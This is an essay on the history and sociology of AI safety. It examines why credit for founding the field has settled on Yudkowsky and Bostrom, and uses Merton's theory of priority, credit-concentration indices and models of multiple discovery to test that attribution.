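# Who gets credit for founding AI safety: applying the sociology of science

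## The early history of AI safety and the idea of scientific credit

AI safety is the study of how to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. Historically, the field has focused on the risk that advanced AI escapes human control. People who write short histories of the field usually name Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher and writer, and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, as its founders. Many others supplied ideas, organisations and money, but these two have received most of the credit, meaning public recognition that a person or group is responsible for an idea, a result or a field.

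Two communities, effective altruism and LessWrong, recur in this history. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and it has become a major source of AI safety's staff and money. LessWrong is a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. He started it with the many essays on reasoning, ethics and AI that he had posted almost daily on the blog Overcoming Bias. Much early AI safety writing appeared on LessWrong.

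Who looks like a founder of AI safety depends partly on how the field is defined. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, write about "AI existential safety", which covers only risks comparable to human extinction in moral weight. Yudkowsky and Bostrom dominate their chapter on the 2000s. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) starts from a wider base: the ethics of technology, the sociology of technology, and safety engineering, whose researchers study accidents in complex systems. Some of the works it cites for that base were published long before Yudkowsky began writing about AI. Even so, it traces alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, to the writings of Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

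### From warnings to a field

Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers and that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control". In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that people who give a task to a machine they cannot interrupt should make sure the machine's purpose is the one they really want.

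I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken wartime codes with Turing, made the best-known argument in 1965. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good called the first machine to surpass people in this way "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. In 1970 he proposed an association to discuss the matter. Luke Muehlhauser, who published a history of the subject on LessWrong in 2012, found no such association until 1991 at the earliest.

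Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, popularised Good's idea in a 1993 essay on the coming "singularity", the point at which superhuman intelligence puts the future beyond human understanding. He considered human extinction as one possible outcome. Vinge's ideas influenced discussion on the extropians mailing list, which enthusiasts for radical technology had used since 1991. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in the list in the 1990s.

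In July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, its first official purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute kept that wording until 2007. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005. In March 2012 Muehlhauser still counted these two as the only major research institutes in the world focused mainly on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

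The subject reached a much larger public in 2014 with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised. At a conference in Puerto Rico in 2015, AI researchers met people who worried about the long-term risks. In 2016 machine learning researchers, several of them at Google and OpenAI, published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper recast part of the worry as engineering questions, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when its instructions mention only the dirt.

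The field is still small. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand did by 2025. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives a similar total, with about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in other work, up from about 400 altogether in 2022. These are rough estimates. 80,000 Hours also reports that nearly 1,000 former students of a single course provider, BlueDot Impact, now hold full-time AI safety roles, which is hard to reconcile with a total of a little over a thousand unless the field has grown a great deal since 2025 or people use the word "role" loosely.

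Published research has grown faster than the workforce. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and found that the share on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. At either rate of growth, most people now in the field joined after the last event in the chronology above, so they know its origins from other people's accounts.

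### Why scientists care who was first

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic analysis of scientific credit in his 1957 paper "Priorities in Scientific Discovery". He asked why scientists quarrel so often, and so bitterly, over who came first. His many examples included Newton's fights with Leibniz over the calculus and with Hooke over optics and gravitation. Merton looked for the cause in the rules of science as an institution. He thought vanity was not enough to explain the fights, because modest people got into them too, and because friends and followers with no discovery of their own at stake often fought harder than the discoverers.

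According to Merton, science exists to extend certified knowledge, and its norms serve that aim. One norm, which he called communism, makes findings common property. A mathematician who publishes a theorem cannot charge others for using it or forbid them to build on it. The author can claim only to have found it, and that claim has value only if colleagues acknowledge it. Recognition therefore serves the purpose that payment serves elsewhere. Merton described "an elaborate system for allocating rewards" to those who live up to the norms, which sociologists call the reward system of science. Citations are the lowest of these rewards, and having a law or unit named after you is near the top. *The reward system of science* (2017) defines recognition as material as well as symbolic, and in practice posts and grants tend to follow reputation.

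Priority matters because science rewards additions to knowledge, and the second person to reach a result adds little, however hard and independently that person worked. Someone who finishes a few weeks late can get no recognition. Scientists have therefore tried to establish when they made their discoveries. Galileo, for example, circulated some of his as anagrams, which fixed a date without revealing the content.

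AI safety was only partly inside this system in its first decade. Its writers mostly posted essays online, and Muehlhauser, by then the Singularity Institute's director, noted that the institute had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming in 2012 than it had published from 2001 to 2011. Citations were also scarce. Muehlhauser admired Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), the institute's first major work, but complained that it hardly cited anything relevant, and he listed more than thirty earlier works that Yudkowsky could have mentioned, including three by Good. In January 2006 Yudkowsky still wrote that, as far as he could discern, "there are no existing major works to cite". Perhaps he meant works on exactly his own problem. Still, readers who learned about the subject from him would have seen few other names, so those other people missed out on the recognition that Merton considered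 a scientist's reward.

### Credit for founding a field

Merton's argument fits discoveries best. A discovery can be written down, so two claimants can compare what they found and when. A third party can also judge between them, though not always fairly. In 1712 the Royal Society appointed a committee on the calculus dispute. The committee found for Newton, who was the society's president and played a large part in writing the report.

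A field has no single founding moment. Muehlhauser's candidates for the first association of the kind Good wanted are the Extropy Institute in 1991 and the Singularity Institute in 2000. Burden and colleagues date the beginning of formal work to the 2000s, *Studying People to Study AI* puts the field's substantial formalisation in the mid-2010s, and 80,000 Hours holds that AI safety "barely existed" before 2017. These dates differ because the sources disagree about what has to exist before there is a field: a discussion group, a body of theory, recognised research on working systems, or a workforce.

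Sources give three versions of the founding of the Singularity Institute, the only founding in this story that has a date. Burden and colleagues credit Yudkowsky alone and don't mention Atkins or Stoeckel. Timelines Wiki lists three founders. Muehlhauser writes that Atkins and Stoeckel discussed a possible organisation with Yudkowsky at a gathering in May 2000, and that Yudkowsky "formed" it in July.

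Founding credit can also go to more than one person. Merton noticed this when he listed the men whom scientists honour as "fathers" of their subjects. Boyle was the father of chemistry, Priestley of pneumatic chemistry, Lavoisier of modern chemistry and Gibbs of physical chemistry. Admirers of a candidate can always add an adjective to give him a title of his own. The calculus could not be divided in this way, which is one reason Newton and Leibniz could not settle their dispute over it.

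No one has the authority to name a field's founders, so whoever writes its histories does it, and early on those people are often insiders. Muehlhauser apologised to his readers for giving Yudkowsky more space than Bostrom or the economist Robin Hanson, explaining that he worked with Yudkowsky. Some readers still objected. One commenter thought it premature to elevate Yudkowsky "to the pantheon of history" and added that this was why outsiders accused the community of worshipping him. People sympathetic to the cause were therefore already arguing over credit in 2012, two years before *Superintelligence* was published.

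### Two kinds of account

A founder-centred account explains a field's origin mainly by the acts of one or a few people. Its defenders can grant that Turing, Wiener and Good saw the danger, but point out that they went back to other work. After nearly half a century of warnings, almost nobody was working on the problem as a job when Yudkowsky began doing so in 2000. By Muehlhauser's reckoning, *Creating Friendly AI* then took on questions that researchers in machine ethics, a neighbouring academic field, had mostly left untouched, including AI that improves itself and AI as a threat to human survival. Bostrom gave the subject an institutional base at Oxford and later wrote a book about it that people outside the field read. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) gives a short version of this account: AI safety "originates with philosophers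 like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky".

Roytburg and Miller also connect later technical problems to the two men. They relate "reward hacking", in which a system scores well on its measure of success without doing what its designers wanted, to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive machines. This similarity does not show that one idea came from the other, because an engineer can run into a badly chosen reward without having read Yudkowsky.

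A collective account explains a field's origin by groups, institutions, earlier ideas and circumstances. On this view, the founders were prominent members of a conversation among many people. Muehlhauser supplies much of the material for this account, although he gives Yudkowsky a lot of space. He reports that members of the early mailing lists discussed Friendly AI and rival proposals long before academic publications made them prominent. *Superintelligence* was published under Bostrom's name alone, but while Bostrom was still writing it, Muehlhauser described it as a book meant to sum up a decade of published and unpublished work by researchers at both institutes. Circumstances that neither man controlled also played a part, above all the rapid progress of machine learning after 2012, which made old warnings sound timely.

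The field's later growth also gives this side some support. 80,000 Hours attributes much of that growth to organised recruitment and training. It cites a survey of several hundred people in AI safety by Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. More than 60% of them named a specific recruitment or training project among the most important influences on their choice of path. 80,000 Hours runs such projects itself, and a survey of people who joined cannot show how many would have joined anyway. Still, the survey suggests that a history ending with the founders' books leaves out how most of the field's staff joined.

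Independent observers have described the community in similar terms. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions and found a close-knit group that relies heavily on trust and reputation. Collective accounts can also be critical. Silva and Oduro, following the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, trace AI safety to a set of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism and effective altruism, and trace those movements in turn to eugenics.

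People on the two sides could agree on nearly every date in the chronology. They disagree about whether someone else, on the same mailing lists or in a machine learning laboratory fifteen years later, would have built much the same field if Yudkowsky and Bostrom had taken up other work. Nobody can rerun history to find out, but we can ask why recognition settled on two names when so many people contributed, and which tools from the sociology and history of science explain it. Perhaps credit is concentrated because the work was, or perhaps much of the concentration came later, through processes such as the Matthew effect, by which already recognised people get more credit than unknown people for comparable work. Both explanations can be partly true, and they require different evidence.

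## Defining "founder" and measuring how concentrated the credit is

The claim that Yudkowsky and Bostrom get most of the credit for founding AI safety is vague, since "founder" can mean several things and "most" doesn't specify a share. Both terms need to be made precise before anyone tries to explain the pattern, because why people remember who wrote the early warnings may have little to do with why they forget who paid for the early research.

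### What a founder does

Someone might earn the title "founder" in at least six ways: by stating the problem, naming it, creating an organisation, recruiting people, paying for the work, or setting a technical agenda. In AI safety, who has the strongest claim depends on which of these is counted.

If founding means stating the problem, then Turing, Wiener and Good have the best claim, or arguably some much earlier writers do. Burden and colleagues find the fear of rebellious creations in *Frankenstein* and in Samuel Butler's 1863 essay "Darwin Among the Machines". Yudkowsky and Bostrom have a better claim to stating a narrower version of the problem. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky asked which values a very powerful AI should have, and proposed that it act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster". Bostrom proposed the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that a system at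 any level of intelligence can have any goal, so a highly intelligent machine may not be benevolent. Defining the problem more precisely therefore moves its first statement later and reduces the number of people who can claim it.

The field has had several names. Yudkowsky wrote about "Friendly AI". Torres's *AI Safety, Explained* (2026) points out that Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. The University of Louisville's *Q&A* (2024) credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with coining "AI safety" in a 2011 publication, which the Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Roman V. Yampolskiy* identifies as "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach". Louisville employs Yampolskiy and the Lifeboat page is a promotional biography, and it would be hard to prove that nobody had put two such common words together before. The phrase has also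 changed its meaning. According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, it used to refer to practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing.

Yudkowsky was the earliest to found an organisation, along with two co-founders whom short histories tend to omit. TIME (2023), for example, credits only him with founding the Singularity Institute. Bostrom followed in 2005 with the Future of Humanity Institute. Many more organisations came later. Stuart Russell, co-author of a widely used AI textbook, led the academics who set up the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. Timelines Wiki lists several organisations that started in 2021, including Anthropic and Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center.

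Recruitment is harder to credit to anyone. Burden and colleagues think the attention from *Superintelligence* and the deep learning revolution together served as "a rallying cry for research talent and funding". Ahmed and colleagues open their ethnography, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student organisation, reads *Superintelligence* there, finds the online forums, and goes to work on language models at a technology company. Bostrom wrote the book and Yudkowsky started one of the forums, but historians are unlikely to record who ran the student organisation.

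The money came from a different group of people. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) includes the gift in its chronology. Other funders have included Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, and Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through the philanthropic arm of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, which went bankrupt the same year. Even the early donors are seldom called founders of AI safety, and few people would give that title to Bankman-Fried, whose gifts came late.

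As for the technical agenda, the strongest candidate is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper whose lead authors were Dario Amodei and Chris Olah. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, credit it with setting the field's early technical agenda. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, list its five problems:

- harmful side effects
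- reward hacking
- supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily check
- safe exploration
- reliable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions

They trace later research on alignment, control and interpretability to that list. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes a rival claim in its staff biography *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, crediting him with "a major role in shaping the technical research agenda" there and at other centres. Both claims could be true, because MIRI's researchers long concentrated on the mathematics of idealised reasoners, while Amodei and Olah wrote about machine learning systems that engineers could already build.

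Yudkowsky and Bostrom each have some claim to credit for ideas, names, organisations and recruits, but very little for money or the 2016 agenda. This breadth helps the founder-centred account, because someone who comes first on only one act and near the top on three others may still be the best short answer to "who founded the field?" But that answer depends on counting the acts together, and a historian who cared mainly about working research programmes could reasonably start with Amodei and Olah.

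### The boundary problem

Suppose everyone agreed on which act counts. They would still have to agree on which field they were discussing.

Roytburg and Miller define safety research by its concern with highly capable systems, deceptive behaviour and existential risk, and they begin with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Jessica Bo and colleagues treat AI safety and AI ethics as parts of one broad community, so they start further back, in fields such as safety engineering. They cite a 1984 work by the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are a normal feature of complex, tightly connected systems such as nuclear plants. Perrow is a plausible founder if the field studies why complicated technology fails, but an odd choice if it studies superintelligence. For alignment alone, Bo and colleagues also name Bostrom and Yudkowsky, so the two papers differ much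 more on what the field includes than on its history.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini find no consensus on what makes a topic part of AI safety. They defend a simple definition they call the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They expect that many safety researchers would agree if asked, but people in the field often treat work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe this mismatch using a distinction from philosophy between a group's manifest concept, which its members believe they are using, and its operative concept, which governs how they sort cases.

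Who counts as a founder depends on which concept of AI safety is used. Under the operative concept, Yudkowsky and Bostrom are hard to leave out. Under the Safety Conception, Blay Whitby has a claim, because he published a book on the need to develop AI in ethical and socially responsible ways in 1988, twelve years before the Singularity Institute existed. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru also have a claim, because they showed in 2018 that the error rates of face-analysis systems differed by skin colour and sex. They came later than Yudkowsky, but they would count as founders of a large part of the field.

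Harding and Kirk-Giannini base their definition on which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, not on the field's history. They argue that a broad concept would help people judge efforts to reduce harm on their merits. A historian could accept this for the present and still hold that Yudkowsky and his colleagues were starting something narrower in 2000. But the narrow definition can make the case for Yudkowsky as founder circular. If "AI safety" means the sort of thing he began doing in 2000, then he founded it by definition, and no evidence about Whitby or Perrow could show otherwise.

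The choice also affects people working now. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that a discipline's boundaries influence whom outsiders regard as its experts and invite into political discussions. Silva and Oduro openly made such a choice in their study of conference papers. They assigned each paper exactly one main class and placed discrimination under ethics, so a paper mainly about biased face recognition could not count as safety. They adopted this division to criticise it, but anyone who reused their data to look for the founders of AI safety would have excluded Buolamwini and Gebru from the start.

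### Exact wording

Writers also differ in how much they claim for the founders. MIRI calls Yudkowsky "a founding researcher of the field of AI alignment", which leaves room for other founders and covers only part of AI safety. IAI's speaker page, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, goes further and says he "founded the field of AI Safety". TIME's author page, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, describes him as "widely regarded as a founder of the field" but doesn't identify who regards him that way. According to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he said in his 2023 talk that he "more or less founded the field two decades ago", when other people saw too little reward in the work to take it up. The Lifeboat Foundation also calls Yampolskiy a "founding researcher".

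Scholars tend to be more guarded. Burden and colleagues say their account of the 2000s will "primarily discuss work by two prominent researchers". They are describing what they chose to cover, but a reader could easily remember it as a verdict on who founded the field. Roytburg and Miller refer to "philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky", where "like" leaves room for other names.

Torres, a critic of the field, considers its traditional aims "broadly pro-extinctionist" because they include replacing humanity with a posthuman species. In Torres's account, AI safety emerged as a subfield of Existential Risk Studies, which Bostrom "(co)founded", and Yudkowsky played a "pivotal role" in developing and popularising AI safety itself. Torres has no wish to flatter either man, so the agreement with friendlier writers carries some weight. But critics also have a reason to emphasise founders,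 because it is easier to tie a field to an ideology by quoting two people than by quoting a thousand.

The longest list comes from Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. He divided the field's members into four waves and called the first wave the founders, meaning the people who set up its early institutions and its stock of shared ideas before about 2015. He named eleven:

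- Eliezer Yudkowsky
- Nick Bostrom
- Robin Hanson, the economist
- Wei Dai, a computer engineer who took part in the early online discussions
- Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind
- Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute
- Anna Salamon, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality
- Carl Shulman, a researcher on long-term risks
- Scott Alexander, a blogger
- Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy
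- Geoff Anders, who founded the research group Leverage

Ngo warned that the whole scheme rested on "fuzzy intuitions gained via gossip and other unreliable sources". He put himself in the third wave, so he was not claiming a founder's credit. His list includes a blogger and a grant-maker, but it omits Brian and Sabine Atkins, who started the Singularity Institute with Yudkowsky and seem to meet his definition exactly. It also omits Amodei, and it places Olah and Christiano, who both worked on "Concrete Problems", in the second wave.

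### A worked example

A count can show how concentrated these attributions are. The usual tool is the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Take each person's share of the credit, s, square it, and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

If one person has all the credit, H is 1. If four people have a quarter each, H is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. The inverse, 1/H, is easier to interpret. It is called the effective number because it is the number of people with equal shares who would produce the same concentration. It is 4 for the four equal founders, and about 1.9 for a group in which one person has 70% of the credit and three others have 10% each.

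Five of the accounts above can serve as data: those of Burden and colleagues, Roytburg and Miller, Bo and colleagues, Torres, and Ngo. The coding rule is to record the people each account presents as starting the field, leaving out forerunners. Each account has one unit of credit, which is split equally among the people on its list. This method, called fractional counting, keeps accounts with long lists from counting more than accounts with short ones.

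Four of the accounts yield Yudkowsky and Bostrom, with half a unit each. Ngo's gives one eleventh of a unit to each of eleven people. Yudkowsky's total is therefore 4 × 1/2 + 1/11, or about 2.09 units out of 5, a share of 0.4182. Bostrom's share is the same. Each of the other nine people has a share of 0.0182. So:

H = 2 × 0.4182² + 9 × 0.0182² ≈ 0.353

1/H ≈ 2.8

Eleven people appear in the data, but the credit is about as concentrated as if fewer than three shared it equally. This figure is only illustrative, because the five accounts are not a random sample of histories of AI safety and the coding counted some cautious sentences as unqualified votes. Other reasonable choices give different results.

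| Change to the count | Effective number of founders |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.8 |
| Leave out Ngo's list | 2.0 |
| Give a full unit to every person on every list | 6.1 |
| Count Turing, Good and Vinge as founders in the account by Burden and colleagues | 3.8 |
| Give the whole of Torres's unit to Yudkowsky | 2.7 |
| Add *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, with "the community" as founder | 3.7 |
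| Treat the four accounts with two founders as a single account | 5.2 |
| Add four biographies of Yudkowsky, with him as sole founder | 1.9 |

Yudkowsky and Bostrom rank highest in every row, but the number of founders varies, mostly because of Ngo's list. Excluding that list leaves exactly two founders, while using it alone gives eleven.

The row for Ahmed and colleagues shows a bias in the method. In introducing their study, they call the ideas of effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk "foundational" to the field and credit overlapping communities with sustaining it, but they single out no founder. An index of named people cannot record such an account, so a coder who follows the rule strictly will drop it, and the sample will lean towards founder-centred histories. Entering "the community" as one more person keeps the account in but treats thousands of people as a single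 claimant.

### Three sources of error

Histories of the field draw on one another, so counting each publication as a separate judgement exaggerates how many people have looked into the matter. Silva and Oduro take much of their account of the field's roots from Ahmed and colleagues and from an article by Gebru and Torres. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* also draws on Ahmed and colleagues for its picture of the community. Bo and colleagues cite both of those works, as well as Roytburg and Miller. Merging all four accounts that name two founders raises the effective number to 5.2, but this surely overcorrects, because Burden and colleagues worked through Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's own writings.

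A measure of how credit is distributed should include copied attributions, because they still spread recognition to new readers. They should be removed if the count is used to argue that Yudkowsky and Bostrom actually founded AI safety, because ten writers who rely on one source provide no more evidence than that source does.

Self-description causes a similar problem. Organisations often print biographies supplied by the subject or a publicist. Hachette Book Group's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes him as "one of the founding researchers of the field of AGI alignment", which is very close to MIRI's wording. TIME's author page says that he has worked on aligning artificial general intelligence since 2001, a claim he also made in his TED talk. These claims may be true, but adding the biographies from MIRI, Hachette, TIME and IAI to the five accounts would lower the effective number from 2.8 to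 1.9, perhaps based on one man's view of his own career. Even a biography written by a stranger is poor evidence, because it is about one person and the writer has little reason to mention rivals.

Fame is also easy to mistake for founding credit. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), NPR's September 2026 guide to the competing factions, is illustrated with a picture of Gebru, Amodei, the White House adviser David Sacks, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li. None of the six is on Ngo's list. They are prominent in the current debate, and some are famous for building or promoting AI. A program that simply counted names would often make this mistake. For example, it would find Bill Gates and Musk in Burden and colleagues' chapter, which mentions them because they praised Bostrom's book.

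The same confusion can inflate Yudkowsky's credit. TIME put him on its 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI, and readers may infer from his prominence that he started the field. To avoid this error, a coder would copy the sentence that credits someone with founding the field and record which act it refers to. With a few dozen histories coded this way, researchers could calculate the index separately for each act. Yudkowsky and Bostrom would probably have large shares of the credit for ideas and organisations and almost none for funding.

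## Testing whether the founding ideas were discovered more than once

Yudkowsky and Bostrom receive much of their credit for ideas. Would somebody else have come up with the same ideas without them? Sociologists approach questions like this by looking for multiple discoveries, or "multiples", which two or more people make independently. A discovery that only one person makes is a "singleton". If an idea was a multiple, no single person was necessary for it, because without one discoverer there would still have been another.

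### From a list of coincidences to a theory

Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for telephone patents at almost the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases in an article called "Are Inventions Inevitable?" Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, summarised the hypothesis that such lists suggest, which is that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He pointed out that this hypothesis was itself a multiple discovery, made by Macaulay, Engels, Einstein and many others, and complained that it had not developed in all that time.

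Merton himself tried to advance the subject in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), for which he had a collection of 264 cases. Historians had treated multiples as curiosities, but Merton argued that singletons were "the residual cases, requiring special explanation" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a University of Turku blog post). He held that all discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that look like singletons.

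The historian John Hedley Brooke explains that Merton used scientists' behavior to argue that a discovery made by only one person could still be a multiple. Scientists worry a great deal about priority, which makes sense only if they expect rivals close behind them. Once one of them publishes, the others stop, so a would-be multiple is recorded as a singleton. The chemist Henry Cavendish is a useful exception because he left many of his results unpublished, and his rivals carried on and made the same discoveries.

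This is a clever argument, but it's hard to see what could count against it, since a believer can always describe a singleton as a race that ended early. Lists of multiples don't settle the matter either. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that they show several people can have the same idea, but not how often this happens. He therefore looked for studies that start from all the work in an area. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said a rival had beaten them to a result at least once, but their answers imply a risk of only about 2.5% per project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model in a shared database, more than one team worked independently on about 2.9% of proteins. These rates make it seem much less likely that multiples are the rule.

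### Three tests

*Multiple Discovery* (2026) defines the term as two or more people expressing a similar theory, model or invention "independently and often simultaneously". This definition provides tests for independence, functional equivalence and closeness in time.

Independence means that neither person got the idea from the other, directly or through a third party. It is the hardest of the three to establish, because historians can sometimes show that someone read a book but can rarely show that someone never heard about an idea in conversation. Functional equivalence means that the two versions do the same job, even if they look different on the page, as Newton's and Leibniz's notations did. Clancy describes one method for finding equivalent papers, which is to look for pairs that later authors keep citing together in the same parenthesis. Equivalence is a matter of degree, and according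 to INSEAD Knowledge, even some of the "paper twins" that such searches find are more alike than others.

If two people independently have an idea within a few years of each other, something in their common circumstances had probably just made it possible. If the second person has the idea fifty years later without knowing of the first, it is a rediscovery, which suggests that the idea could have been found for a long time but few people looked. If the second person learned the idea from the first, it is an inheritance and counts as one discovery, however many years separate them.

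### What chance alone would produce

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, pictured a thousand blindfolded men reaching up to pick from a tree with a thousand apples. Some apples attract several hands, some attract one and some attract none. If the apples are possible discoveries and μ is the average number of people who make each one, the Poisson formula gives the probability that exactly k people make a particular discovery:

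P(k) = μᵏe^(−μ) / k!

With a mean of 1, P(0) and P(1) both equal e⁻¹, or about 0.37. So 37% of possible discoveries have no discoverer, another 37% have exactly one, and the remaining 26% have two or more. Only the 63% with at least one discoverer can appear in the historical record. Of those, 0.368/0.632, or 58%, are singletons, meaning they have exactly one discoverer.

| Mean number of discoverers | Nobody | One person | Two or more | Singletons among discoveries made |
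|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 97.5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 58% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 16% |

The model supports only part of Merton's view. Every apple in it had the same chance of attracting several hands, so each singleton is a multiple "in principle", and luck alone explains why only one hand reached it. But with a mean of one hand per apple, more than a third of the possible discoveries are never made, so anyone who uses the model to explain away singletons can't also claim that discoveries are inevitable.

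The top row, where nearly all the apples are unpicked, roughly matches the rates of 2% to 3% that Clancy found. Those rates cover only the year or so that a project takes, so a missed idea gets further chances. Clancy calculates that if a rival's chance of publishing an idea stays at 2% to 3% a year, there is still a 54% to 67% chance that nobody will publish it in the next twenty years. He thinks independent discovery is more common for ideas that people know will be important. That exception may not apply to AI safety, because few people in 1965 expected Good's argument to matter much.

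The formula also assumes that researchers can't see one another's work. *Busses come in threes, why do proofs come in twos?* (2011), a blog post that applies the same mathematics to theorems, makes this assumption explicit. The assumption suits mathematicians on opposite sides of the Cold War quite well, but not people on the same mailing list. The post also measures time from when researchers first conceive of the theorem as a conjecture, and the worry about AI has no such starting date.

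### Forty million papers

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to test Merton on a much larger scale, with a database of over 40 million journal articles. Nobody can read that many papers to see which ones made the same discovery, so they needed a stand-in for functional equivalence, and they used the disruption index. It sorts later papers into those that cite a given paper but none of its references (Nᵢ), those that cite both (Nⱼ), and those that cite only the references (Nₖ). Then:

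D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

If the three counts are 60, 20 and 20, D is 0.4. A high score means that later writers stopped citing the older work. Li and colleagues argue that a paper with a high score has mainly displaced its own most-cited reference. If two papers have each displaced the same reference, Li and colleagues treat them as versions of the same breakthrough. For example, Alonzo Church in 1936 and Turing in 1937 each reformulated a result that Kurt Gödel had published in 1931.

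Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, grouped them by most-cited reference, and counted the size of each group. The Poisson model predicts almost no very large groups, but the data had a long tail with far more of them. The same shape appeared in Merton's 264 cases, in a later collection of 1,434 multiples, and in 880 from a protein database. They conclude that Merton had the mathematics wrong but was right about the main point, and that breakthroughs are "inevitable under the right intellectual conditions".

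The long tail is probably real, since it appears in four collections assembled in different ways, but it doesn't show that discoveries are inevitable. The data include only discoveries that somebody made, so we can't use them to count the possible breakthroughs that nobody made. If anything, a long tail should make us expect more of these. Suppose half of all possible discoveries are fashionable, with a mean of 1.9 discoverers, and the other half are obscure, with a mean of 0.1. The overall mean is still 1, but 53% of possible discoveries are never made, compared with 37% when all are equally popular.

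The stand-in for equivalence is also loose. Li and colleagues found that a high-scoring paper and its most-cited reference share a field label 62% of the time, against 1.5% by chance. This is good evidence that the two papers are related, but a label like "molecular biology" covers many different discoveries. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, found a worse problem. If one of two twin papers cites the other, any later paper that cites both seems to be citing the first along with one of its references. In the extreme case, that one citation moves the first paper's score from 1, the maximum, to −1, the minimum. The ten landmark papers on which the disruption index disagreed most with Kim and colleagues' own measure all belonged to simultaneous breakthroughs. The index is therefore poorly suited to counting twins, because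 it tends to miss them.

The third difficulty is independence, because two papers can displace the same predecessor when one team has learned from the other. Li and colleagues partly concede this in the heading of their main chart, where they write that multiples "are not independent". One of their examples is the double helix, which Watson and Crick proposed in 1953. Li and colleagues say that Franklin and Gosling proposed it independently, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results before they finished their model.

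### Machines that escape control

The idea that machines might escape human control looks at first like a multiple with many discoverers. Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would one day "hold the real supremacy over the world". Turing said in 1951 that he expected machines to take control. Good wrote in 1959 that very capable machines might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and he thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

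Butler, Turing and Good fail the test of independence, or nearly fail it. Turing mentioned Butler's novel *Erewhon*, which grew out of the 1863 essay, in his sentence about machines taking control. Good worked with Turing during the war and had ample opportunity to hear his views on thinking machines. Their work is better described as one idea that passed, over a century, from Butler to Turing and probably on to Good.

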